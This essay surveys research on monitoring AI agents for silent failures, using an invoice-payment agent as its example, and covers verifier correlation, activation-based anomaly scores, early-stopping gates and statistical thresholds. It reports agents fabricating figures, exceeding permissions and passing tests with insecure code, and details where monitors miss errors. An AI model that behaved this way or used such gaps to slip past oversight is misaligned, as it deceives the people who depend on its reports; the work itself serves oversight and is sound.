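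A verifier also won't disagree with the agent when both make the same mistake. If both models read a smudged 1 as a 7, the verifier will confirm the wrong amount. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Bodhwani and colleagues saw a similar bias on customer-service runs. Compared with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale.

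Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Nine models with that correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent voters, by the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right in more than 99.9% of such cases. Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

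The correlation can be higher among the strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The same correlation increases joint errors by a larger factor when errors are rare. Two independent verifiers that each miss 8% of failures would both miss only 0.6%, so even a few shared errors would multiply that figure.

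The correlation between these leading models and smaller open ones was only about 0.07. Adding weaker judges therefore brought in more independent evidence but didn't guarantee better decisions. A mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

These experiments used questions and short texts, and none measured how often two judges miss the same failed payment. The closest evidence from agents comes from Bodhwani and colleagues, who used judges to pick the better of two agents with similar success rates. The best single judge chose the worse agent in 31% of pairs, and averaging four judges gave the same error rate. The correlation of 0.5 in the table seems realistic for similar judges that read the same log.

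Giving verifiers different evidence may help more than using different models. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tested one judge model for detecting harmful actions, giving it either the record of a run or the state the run left behind. Their counts imply a correlation of only about 0.26 between the two versions' misses. For invoices, a judge that reads the log would probably pair better with a program that compares the ledger with the supplier's electronic file than with a second judge that reads the log.

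### When every check agrees and the work is still wrong

The agent, its tests and its reviewers may all agree because none of them checked the relevant property. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* reports 170 silent failures of this kind, in which code passed its tests but was insecure.

In one illustrative case, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from a user's input, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they checked only that the program worked on harmless inputs.

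The researchers found such cases with a program that scans code for known weaknesses and a scoring rule for how easily an attacker could exploit them. Together these flagged 252 of the 1,030 runs, and manual review confirmed 170 of those (67%). Nobody reviewed the runs that passed both checks, so the number of insecure results they missed is unknown. In 48% of the confirmed cases the agent had left out a necessary protection, in 31% it had introduced a new weakness, and in 21% it had attempted a defence that an attacker could get around.

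Most of the multi-agent systems included a reviewer, but it rarely flagged the problem. In one run, the planning agent left out the requirement that users be able to open files only in a safe folder. The coding agent followed the plan and the reviewer checked the program against it, so all three agreed despite the omission.

The failures also recurred across the seven agent frameworks in the study. Of the 170 failures, 107 came from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks produced the same type of weakness. On four tasks, six of the seven did. A company that ran several frameworks and accepted the majority's solution would have accepted insecure code on those four tasks. All seven frameworks used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the experiment can't show whether the recurrence comes from the model, the prompts or the tasks.

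### What a verdict proves

A disagreement shows that either the agent or the verifier is wrong. The chance that it's the agent depends on how often the agent fails and on the verifier's false-halt rate. If the agent reports a payment and the ledger still has none after the normal delay, the agent is almost certainly wrong. But if a judge that has read only the reply objects, the objection may mean nothing, as in Mohammadi's experiment. Agreement shows only that the verifier found no fault in the evidence it examined, and how much this lowers the chance of failure depends on how many failures the verifier usually misses.

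The two verifiers in the earlier calculation show how much each outcome changes the odds. If 5% of invoices fail, a single verifier's objection raises the probability of failure to 46%, and its approval lowers it to 1.1%. With two verifiers, the probabilities are:

| Verdicts on an invoice the agent reports as paid | Chance it is wrong, independent errors | Chance it is wrong, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
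| Neither flags it | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Only one flags it | 15% | 15% |
| Both flag it | 93% | 59% |

Correlation between the verifiers weakens the evidence when they agree, whether they accept or reject the invoice. It doesn't change the evidence from a split verdict, because higher correlation makes split verdicts rarer by the same proportion among good and bad invoices.

An invoice with a split verdict and a 15% chance of failure is probably fine, but the risk is above the 10% threshold for holding a payment. If only 1% of invoices fail, a split verdict means a 3% chance of failure, and the company should release the payment. If both verifiers object, the chance of failure is at least 22% even at that 1% rate, which is enough to hold the invoice but not to conclude that the agent was wrong.

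## Does unusual behaviour mean the output is wrong?

An anomaly score requires only a record of runs that went well, whereas a verifier needs something to check the agent's work against, such as a ledger or a rule. A trigger based on the score can therefore hold the payment from an unusual run before anyone knows whether anything is wrong with it. This makes sense only if unusual runs fail more often than others.

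### How to build an anomaly score

The company first collects trusted runs, meaning runs that later evidence confirmed as successful. For an invoice, the evidence could be a supplier's statement that matches the payment. The company then describes each run in numbers, such as its length, the order of its tool calls, or an embedding of its text (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). A company that runs the model on its own computers can also record activations, the numbers the model computes internally before it writes each token. Providers that sell access to a model usually don't reveal its activations.

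Naagarajan and Streif read the activations at each step, just before the agent acts. For each of these numbers they compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the steps of the trusted runs. The anomaly score of step t is

**zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d**,

where hₜ is the list of activations at that step and d is its length, 4,096 for the smaller Llama model they tested. The double bars mean squaring the entries, adding them up and taking the square root. The result is roughly how many standard deviations the step lies from normal.

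Suppose the list had only two entries, the number of words the agent wrote and the number of records it fetched. Trusted steps average 40 words with a standard deviation of 10, and 3 records with a standard deviation of 1. A step with 50 words and 4 records is one standard deviation above average on both, so its score is √((1² + 1²)/2), or 1. A step with 70 words and 7 records is three and four standard deviations above average, so it scores √((3² + 4²)/2), or about 3.5. A run gets the score of its most unusual step, so a run with these two steps scores about 3.5.

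To set the threshold, the company decides what share of good runs it is willing to stop. If it has 200 trusted runs and accepts a false-halt rate of 10%, the threshold is the score that 20 of them exceed. If that score is 2.2, the company holds the run that scored 3.5. The method's main attraction is that it requires no examples of failures, but without them the company can't measure its recall.

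A trusted run also looks too normal if the company compares it with a reference that includes that same run. On one set of 165 runs, leaving each successful run out of its own reference lowered AUROC from 0.842 to 0.781.

Naagarajan and Streif combine three signals into one score: the activation distance, the distance of the run's text from trusted text, and whether any tool returned an error. They express each signal in standard deviations from its trusted mean and add the results with equal weights. Tuning the weights on labelled failures raised AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes another method that learns only from successful runs. It models how such runs normally develop and looks for the step at which a failed run departs from that pattern.

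### Results on 660 customer-service runs

Naagarajan and Streif's main test used 660 runs in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters served simulated airline and retail customers. A run counted as successful if it left the database in the right state, and only 64 did. The AUROC of each signal was:

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
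| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the text | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Similarity to trusted text | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Judge model | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The judge labelled 99% of the runs as failures, so the researchers ranked the runs by the probability it assigned to failure. The ranking was still no better than guessing. The judge was given only the transcript, and a successful run could end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one. The researchers tested only one judge model, without access to the database, so the result is weak evidence about judges that can inspect the agent's work.

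The text score depended heavily on which model played the customer. In a smaller comparison, replacing GPT-4o with an open model in that role cut the text score's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation score's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A company that scores text could see a similar drop if its suppliers changed how they write.

### Is the score only measuring length?

Counting steps takes almost no compute and reached an AUROC of 0.716, so a more complicated score has to beat that figure, not just the 0.5 expected by chance. The activation score did, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.71 to 0.86 for activations, 0.65 to 0.78 for steps). Removing the part of the activation score that text length could predict lowered its AUROC to 0.679.

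Run length is hard to use as a sign of failure because the pattern depends on which runs are compared. In the table, failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, but failed retail runs were slightly shorter. For coding agents, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 13% to 83% longer on average, depending on the agent and the benchmark. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) also found that failed runs were longer for each of 19 coding agents, across 9,374 runs. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer (44.0 steps against 39.6). Agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often, while better agents may take more steps because they read and test more. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length alone to detect failure.

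Any anomaly score can reflect task difficulty in the same way. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score.

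The same thing happened on real benchmarks. A predictor given only how often the same model had failed at the task scored 0.945 on 80,036 coding runs. In another collection, three simple measures of length beat a classifier trained on activations when all runs were compared together, but they scored 0.502 to 0.503 among attempts by one model at one task.

Naagarajan and Streif's 0.787 also comes from comparing runs on different tasks, so part of it may reflect how difficult the customers' requests were. An anomaly score that reflects difficulty would still be useful for invoices, because the company wants to hold the ones most likely to be wrong, whatever the reason. But the company might predict errors just as well from the number of pages, the currency and the supplier's history, which it knows before the agent starts. A fair test would compare the anomaly score with those facts as well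 as with run length.

### Most of the failures were agents giving up

Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the right state. The agent took a step that made this impossible in only 66 of the 596 failures (11%). In the rest, it stopped with the task undone, often by transferring the customer to a human.

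Giving up early changes what the agent does and writes, which probably makes the failure easier to detect with an anomaly score. It doesn't help a detector that looks for loops, and one such detector found repeated actions in only 27% of the failed runs, compared with 14% of the successful ones. A search for phrases typical of giving up reached an AUROC of only 0.594, so it could not replace the activation score.

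Some of these runs also contained tool errors, which an ordinary alarm could catch. To isolate silent failures, the researchers pooled runs from several batches and kept only those without a tool error, leaving 73 failures and 62 successes. On these runs, the activation score had an AUROC of 0.624, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.72. The text score had an AUROC of 0.582, with an interval that included 0.5. For an agent that fails without raising errors, 0.624 is a more realistic expectation than 0.787.

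An invoice agent is more likely to post a wrong amount than to give up, so the tests on arithmetic and financial questions may be closer to its work. In those tests, the agents had a calculator, and a failure was a wrong answer. Across seven combinations of model and question set, the activation score had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81. Text length had a higher AUROC in two of the seven and an equal one in a third.

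Naagarajan and Streif advise ranking runs for human review, partly because of the low precision in the earlier cost calculation. At that precision, holding a payment for a clerk to check can still be worthwhile, but cancelling it automatically would be hard to defend. Ranking also works better than a fixed threshold when scores shift. If every score rises after a software update, a clerk who reviews the 200 most unusual invoices still reviews 200, whereas a fixed threshold might stop thousands. They also warn that someone could use a detector that costs little to run to drop failing runs quietly, so they want its alerts kept in the audit trail.

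### Why IBM's detector was 98% accurate

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues at IBM Research report much better results in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025). They collected 4,275 runs of a stock-market assistant and 894 runs of a research-writing assistant, and described each run by 16 features, such as its duration and the number of tool calls. They then compared XGBoost, which learns from labelled examples of normal and anomalous runs, with SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal runs. XGBoost was 98% accurate on the stock-market runs and 95% accurate on the research-writing runs, while SVDD was 96% and 90% accurate.

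Anomalous runs were in the majority. The stock-market data contain 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs. These add up to 4,725, which is also the product of the 525 prompts, three styles of instruction and three models, so the stated total of 4,275 probably has two digits swapped. A detector that called every run anomalous would be about 62% accurate on this data set and 64% on the other. The reported precision and recall make it possible to work out how each method treated normal runs:

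| Data set | Method | Accuracy | Anomalous runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | XGBoost | 98.0% | 97.0% | 0.4% |
| Stock market | SVDD | 96.5% | 96.3% | 3.3% |
| Research writing | XGBoost | 94.8% | 98.8% | 12% |
| Research writing | SVDD | 89.6% | 97.7% | 24% |

Although SVDD was nearly 90% accurate on the research-writing data, it would stop about a quarter of normal runs. If only 5% of runs were anomalous, about one in six of the runs it stopped would be anomalous. The share of normal runs stopped is uncertain because the test set had only 49 of them.

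The labels matter even more than the class balance. Pathak and colleagues called a run anomalous if it departed from the path an expert had set for the prompt, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. None of these criteria depends on whether the final answer was right. An assistant that looked up two share prices with two calls to the same tool would count as anomalous even if both prices were correct, while one that followed the expected path but misquoted a price would count as normal. The paper lists missing details in the final answer as a silent failure, but its labels do not cover them.

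The features also nearly contain the labels. The most useful ones included the number of tool calls, the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. A run with more total steps than distinct steps has repeated something, and repetition was one of the labelling criteria. XGBoost's task was therefore much easier than that of Naagarajan and Streif's detector, which had to predict the state of a database from the agent's behaviour.

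XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market data. Most of these were short runs that took the wrong path without a loop or an error, the cases most like a silent failure. SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The IBM result is still useful if the path itself matters, because a detector of this kind could catch, for example, a run that skips a required approval.

### What artificially damaged runs can show

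Natural failures are scarce and expensive to label, so researchers sometimes create their own. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with successful runs from five areas, including mathematics, web browsing and simulated household tasks. They changed one step in each run and had a language model write the rest so that it followed from the change. Some changes introduced faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call. Others added a loop or a detour, or made the agent continue after the task had become impossible or was already finished.

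This produced 31,742 damaged runs, each paired with its original. The researchers had chosen the type and location of each fault, so labelling them took no extra work. When people checked 500 samples, they agreed with the type of fault in 96% and with its location in 95%. Pairing prevents a detector from succeeding just by recognising hard tasks, since each task appears once with damage and once without.

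A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on these pairs, had 83% precision and 82% recall on runs it had not seen. It identified the exact faulty step, with a matching description, in 54% of cases. Before training, its recall was 69% and it found the step in under 6% of cases. When the household tasks were left out of the training data, detection on those tasks was almost as good as when they were included, but the model found the faulty step in only 38% of cases instead of 53%.

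So a small model can learn to recognise known kinds of damage, even in an unfamiliar area. The test doesn't measure how often agents fail in these ways, and a detector might partly learn the style of the model that wrote the damaged endings. In about a third of the damaged runs, the only damage is wasted steps, and the agent still completes the task. Stopping one of those runs would be a false halt if the company cares only about the result.

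Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors on both artificial and natural failures. The monitors were trained only on healthy runs and tracked each step's text, token probabilities and tool use. On artificial faults, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the data set, but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. On natural failures, the monitors' AUROC was only 0.31 to 0.42, so they usually rated failed runs as more normal than good ones. They caught one of three fabrications. There were few natural failures, but these results are a reason to be wary of recall measured only on artificial faults.

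### A new method looks abnormal, a fluent error looks normal

Suppose Northgate starts sending electronic invoices. The agent reads the data directly, skips the scanning tool and finishes in three calls instead of eight. The payment is correct, but the trigger holds it because the run differs from every run in the trusted set. Credit notes, foreign currencies and new suppliers would also cause false halts, and the same few suppliers would repeatedly wait for payment.

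*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) gives some evidence of how well typical behaviour indicates a correct output. Lee studied 22 models that each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. For each task, the usual tools were those that more than half of the successful runs had used. A run's score was the number of usual tools it used, divided by the number of different tools that were either usual or used in that run. If the usual tools are for reading an invoice, finding an order and posting a payment, a run that uses all three and also searches the email scores 3/4.

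Lee then compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, which rules out task difficulty as an explanation. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average, so typical behaviour is some evidence of success. But the successful runs were more typical in only about 60% of the 488 comparisons. The score is also less informative for tasks with two valid methods, because the list of usual tools may then contain only the tools both methods share.

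Missing a wrong output because the agent behaved normally is the more dangerous mistake for payments. An agent that pays the wrong one of two suppliers called Northgate may use the same tools in the same order as usual and write its usual closing note. In one of Dubey's examples, an agent made up a figure and the behaviour score stayed flat. On a separate collection of unsafe runs, Dubey's monitor caught 51% of those in which the agent exceeded its permissions but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

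Combining different kinds of features catches more failures but still misses many. Naagarajan and Streif compared the activation and text scores on 144 failures, with each score set to stop 10% of good runs. Both scores flagged 62 failures, the activation score alone flagged another 18, the text score alone flagged another 28, and neither flagged the remaining 36. The activation score could detect a call with an invented order number, #W0000000, whose wording looked ordinary. The text score was better at detecting a short hand-off, which gave the activation score little to measure.

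When a correct value is available, checking the output against it works better than monitoring behaviour. Dubey wrote a program that recomputed each run's stated total from the results its tools had returned. The program caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 good runs. On the same runs, the behaviour monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of good runs.

### Failures among the trusted runs

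A company that trusts every run that drew no complaint will include some silent failures in its reference. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs until they made up 30% of the trusted set. The activation score's AUROC barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.849, but the text score's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation reference averages over steps, and most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the failures have little effect on it. The text reference has one entry per run, so each failure adds its unusual wording to the reference.

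The threshold can be wrong even if the AUROC is stable. If the company sets it so that 10% of the trusted runs exceed it, but 30% of the trusted runs are hidden failures, at most a third of those failures can exceed it. Recall on similar failures would then be about a third at best, however well the score ranks them. The effect is much smaller if only 5% of the trusted runs are hidden failures. At the error rates used in the cost calculation, the trigger would then stop about 7% of good runs instead of 10%, and recall would fall from 63% to about 60%.

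Repeated failures of one kind are harder to deal with. If the agent has always skipped the second page of an invoice and nobody has noticed, skipping it counts as normal, and a run that reads both pages gets a higher anomaly score. Before trusting a run, the company therefore needs to confirm it with evidence from outside the agent and give suppliers time to complain.

### After a change of model or domain

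An anomaly score is specific to the agent and the kind of work it was fitted on. Dubey fitted a monitor to a Qwen model and then used it on a Llama model with the same tasks and tools. AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on healthy runs of the Llama model raised AUROC to 0.885. If the invoice company changed models without refitting its monitor, the same false-alarm rate would put about 7,125 of 9,500 good payments on hold on the first day.

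Smaller changes weaken detection less. When Naagarajan and Streif kept the same model and tasks but made the model's word choice more random, the old reference gave an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.814 for a new one. They still advise a separate reference for each domain, and regular checks. A company that adds expense claims to its invoice pipeline should therefore score the claims against a reference of their own.

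Rebuilding the reference takes fewer runs than setting the threshold. In one test, the activation score's AUROC stayed above 0.80 with as few as five trusted runs. But with 20 trusted runs, a threshold set for a 10% false-halt rate depends on the two highest scores. Even with 200, the actual rate could easily be from 6% to 14%. Until the company has a few hundred confirmed runs from the new model, it can use the score to decide which invoices a clerk sees first, but shouldn't rely on the threshold.

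Refitting may also fail to restore the old performance. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were harder to predict from behaviour. When comparing attempts at the same task, their predictor had an AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models also differed in ways other than ability, so ability may not be the cause. A company that upgrades its agent should measure recall again on known failures, because the new agent's mistakes may look much more like its successes.

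## How early can a run be stopped without stopping too many good ones?

A single check just before payment can prevent the loss, but by then the agent has done nearly all its work. Checking after every step could stop a failing run sooner, before the agent wastes more work or does something hard to undo, such as closing the wrong purchase order. But each extra check could also stop a good run by mistake.

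Suppose the harness checks each invoice run six times and each check passes 98% of good runs. If all six checks stop the same good runs, 98% survive. If the checks err independently, 0.98⁶, or 88.6%, survive, and if no two checks stop the same good run, 88% do. Out of 9,500 good invoices a day, the company would hold between 190 and 1,140. The false-halt rate for the whole run therefore can't be worked out from the 2% rate at one check alone, because it also depends on the number of checks and how much their mistakes overlap.

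As with an anomaly score, the company can instead set the threshold for whole runs, using the highest score each trusted run reached at any check. This accounts for all the checks at once, however much they overlap.

### A gate after each of six rounds

Stopping a run earlier saves more work but relies on less evidence, and a single threshold for every check ignores this tradeoff. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the threshold vary from check to check. They tested agents built on three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two simulated environments: TextCraft, where the agent makes an item by working through recipes, and WebShop, where it finds and buys a product that fits a request. They recorded 800 runs for each pair of model and environment.

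After each of the first six rounds, a simple classifier called a probe uses the model's activations at the end of its latest action to estimate the chance that the run will fail. On TextCraft, the probe's AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.86 after the first round. On WebShop, its AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. A classifier that used only visible behaviour, such as error messages and token probabilities, was barely better than guessing after the first round.

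At each round, a gate stops the run if the estimate is above that gate's threshold. Each gate has a budget, the share of good runs it must let through, and an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound converts this budget into a threshold. For example, if 100 good calibration runs reach a gate with a 95% budget, the threshold may stop only one of them. At 95% confidence, the true false-halt rate could be as high as 4.7% if one run is stopped, but 6.2% if two are, which is over the 5% limit.

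The researchers then searched for the best set of budgets. Each of the six gates could have one of six budgets from 85% to 100%, where 100% turns the gate off, so there were 46,656 combinations. For each combination, they set the thresholds on a fifth of the tasks and simulated all the gates on another fifth. They kept only combinations in which the share of good runs that passed every gate was at least two percentage points above the target, then chose the one that saved the most tokens. If no combination qualified, the system stopped no runs. They measured the results on the remaining tasks and repeated the procedure with 20 random divisions of the data.

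| Environment and model | Tokens saved, 90% of good runs to survive: six gates | Best single gate | Tokens saved, 95% to survive: six gates | Best single gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% | 14.3% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% | 3.8% |
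| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% | 8.0% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% | 1.1% |

Giving all six gates the same budget saved at most 8.3%. The search did better because it could leave a gate off until the probe became reliable for that model.

The average survival rate stayed within 2.4 points of its target in every case, but a company would calibrate only once and might get a worse result than the average. In a separate test on TextCraft, the survival rate fell below the target in up to 4 of 20 splits of the data, and in up to 12 without the two-point margin.

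The rule for stopping nothing matters when few runs succeed. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts. The gates mostly let runs continue, saving 2% to 4% of tokens and keeping at least 96% of good runs on average.

Losing one good run in ten for these savings may be acceptable if the agent only has to retry a crafting game. With invoices, suppose the agent's remaining work costs €1 and a check before payment would catch the failure anyway. Stopping a failing run early then saves only €1, while stopping a good run still costs €20, so the company should stop early only if the chance of failure is above 20/21, or about 95%. If collecting the labelled runs costs as much as 800 ordinary runs, a 45% saving also takes about 1,800 runs to recover that cost, before counting the cost of monitoring.

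### How many good runs a promise needs

Ruan and colleagues propose a final test that gives a firmer guarantee. The company freezes the gates, applies them to n new good runs and computes a binomial bound for the whole set of gates. The bound holds however many combinations the company searched earlier, because that search didn't use the new runs.

Even a perfect result has a limit. If the true survival rate is s, the chance that all n good runs survive is sⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of s at which that chance falls to 5%, so

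sⁿ = 0.05, which gives **s = 0.05^(1/n)**.

With 114 good runs, the bound is 97.4%. Promising 98% requires 149 good runs and promising 99% requires 299, however good the signal is. If the gates stop even one run in the sample, promising 99% requires 473.

An invoice company whose agent succeeds 95% of the time would need to check about 315 invoices to find 299 good ones. If its agent succeeded only as often as Qwen3-1.7B does on ALFWorld, the company would need to check about 1,350.

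The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Eight attempts at one TextCraft recipe resemble one another, and so do 50 invoices from one supplier. A sample of 299 good invoices from six suppliers therefore supports a weaker guarantee than 299 independent runs would.

### Warnings with a chosen horizon

Providers of hosted models usually don't expose the models' activations, so many companies would need a monitor that reads only the log. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns from the final outcomes of past runs. It turns the text of each step into weighted word counts and assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 kinds of event. The monitor learns which kinds to use based on what helps predict failure. It learns them together with a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the events and updates the risk after every step.

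The user chooses a warning horizon. With a horizon of three, the monitor estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within three more steps. With an unlimited horizon, it estimates the chance of failure at any later point.

The researchers used about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks, covering web browsing (WebArena), customer service (tau2-bench), command-line work and a mix of other tasks. They set each threshold for a false-halt rate of 10%. Averaged over the horizons, recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on tau2-bench. The average lead, counting missed failures as zero, was 15% to 39% of the run's length, compared with 3% to 12% for older log-analysis methods. One older method caught every failure on three benchmarks, but mostly just before the run ended.

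A longer horizon gives an earlier warning but often misses more failures. On tau2-bench, where runs average 15.5 steps, a horizon of three gave a recall of 99.7% and a lead of 16.5% of the run, or roughly two to three steps. An unlimited horizon gave a recall of 87.8% and a lead of 55%, or eight to nine steps. In one phone-support run, the first alert came at step 13 of 20. The agent kept repeating repairs without changing the phone's network mode, then handed the customer over with the fault unresolved.

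A network that read the word counts directly ranked risks slightly better, so the events don't improve the warnings. They do help explain failures, because the researchers could turn the event sequences into maps averaging 5 to 32 states and see where a failed run left the path of a successful one.

An invoice company may get lower recall than the reported figures. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the monitor could have learned which tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues did not test the monitor on new tasks or new agents.

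### Why a conformal bound holds only on average

Huang and colleagues set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. For tau2-bench they had 718 good calibration runs. They sorted these by each run's highest score, from lowest to highest, and placed the threshold just above the 648th, which left 70 runs above it. If a new good run is like the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 719 places in a ranking that includes it. The chance that it lands above the 648th run is therefore 71/719, or 9.9%.

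That 9.9% is an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. If the good runs in its actual sample happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low for every later run. With 718 good runs, the true false-halt rate could easily be 8% or 12%.

On tau2-bench, the rate in the test data was 10.8% to 13.1%, depending on the horizon. All 18 monitors, three for each of six horizons, exceeded 10%. This is weaker evidence of a fault than 18 independent results would be, because the monitors shared one calibration sample and one test sample, so a single unlucky draw could have raised all their rates.

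A binomial threshold is stricter because it has to hold, with 95% confidence, for the particular sample used to set it. For the same 718 runs and a 10% limit, it would allow only about 58 runs above the threshold, compared with 70 under the conformal rule. The gap is proportionally wider in small samples. With 100 good runs and a 5% limit, the conformal rule allows four and the binomial rule allows one. Ruan and colleagues compared the two at a single gate with a 95% target. Average survival was 93.3% to 95.4% with the conformal rule, which missed the target for two of the three models. With the binomial rule it was 96.6% to 97.7%, but the gate saved fewer tokens. The binomial rule is probably the better choice for a company that calibrates once and then processes 10,000 invoices a day.

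### Adding up evidence at every step

A threshold on the highest score reacts only to the worst moment of a run, although several mild doubts can be stronger evidence than one serious one. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, combine all the scores so far into one ratio:

**M = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a good run).**

Suppose a verifier checks each step of an invoice run and flags 30% of steps in failing runs and 10% in good ones, independently from step to step. Each flagged step multiplies M by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. M starts at 1, so if the first three steps are all flagged, it reaches 27.

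In a good run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1 up to rounding. M therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and makes only fair bets. If more than one such gambler in 20 ever reached €20, gamblers who stopped at that point would leave with more than €1 on average, which fair bets don't allow. So M reaches 20 in at most 5% of good runs, however many times the harness checks. In general, a threshold of 1/α keeps the false-halt rate at or below α, a result known as Ville's inequality.

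In ten-step runs, stopping at the first doubt would catch 97% of failures but also halt 65% of good runs. Waiting until M reaches 20 would halt only 1% of good runs but catch just 28% of failures. That false-halt rate is well below 5% because the same threshold has to be safe for runs of any length.

The two probabilities in M are unknown in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate M from labelled runs, with a separate classifier for each step. Errors in the estimates can push the 1/α rule's false-halt rate above its target, and a version of the rule did exceed its target on several data sets. They therefore take the highest value of M from each run in a separate set of good runs, and use a binomial bound to set the final threshold from those values.

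The method was tested on six sets of mathematics problems and other questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the allowed false-halt rate was 40%, which would be too high to be useful for payments. The method caught 78% of failures and stopped 31% of good runs. A binomial threshold on the verifier's worst single score caught 36% of failures and stopped 12% of good runs. Stopping whenever the verifier's estimated chance of success fell below 40% caught 84% of failures but stopped 60% of good runs.

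The savings were also modest on one set of competition mathematics problems, where the method used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84%. At best, the method kept 90% of the correct answers while using 80% of the tokens.

Correcting the verifier's probabilities wouldn't solve the problem of false halts. In an example from the paper, 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance, and the verifier reports both figures correctly. Stopping every run whose chance of success is 1% or less would still stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-chance group is so large that it produces about as many successes as the other group.

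### Why the early results disagree

Ruan and colleagues could predict many failures after one round, whereas Li and colleagues found stated confidence nearly useless halfway through long research tasks. Three other experiments help explain the difference:

| Experiment | Signal | Agent's model | When | AUROC | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Activations | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Round 1 | From near 0.5 to 0.86 | Different tasks |
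| Li and colleagues | Stated confidence | 27 billion to a trillion | Halfway | 0.60 at most, on average | Different tasks |
| Liang and colleagues | Recent steps, read by trained 7-billion-parameter models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Step 5 | 0.64 | Different tasks |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Activations | Two open models, one with 35 billion | Turns 1 to 10 | 0.51 | Same task |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Counts of actions so far | Four pairings of model and framework | 20,000 tokens | 0.50 | Same task |

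Part of the difference comes from the signal. Activations can contain information that the agent doesn't report or show in its behaviour. Using visible behaviour instead cut the savings on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B from 42% to 10%.

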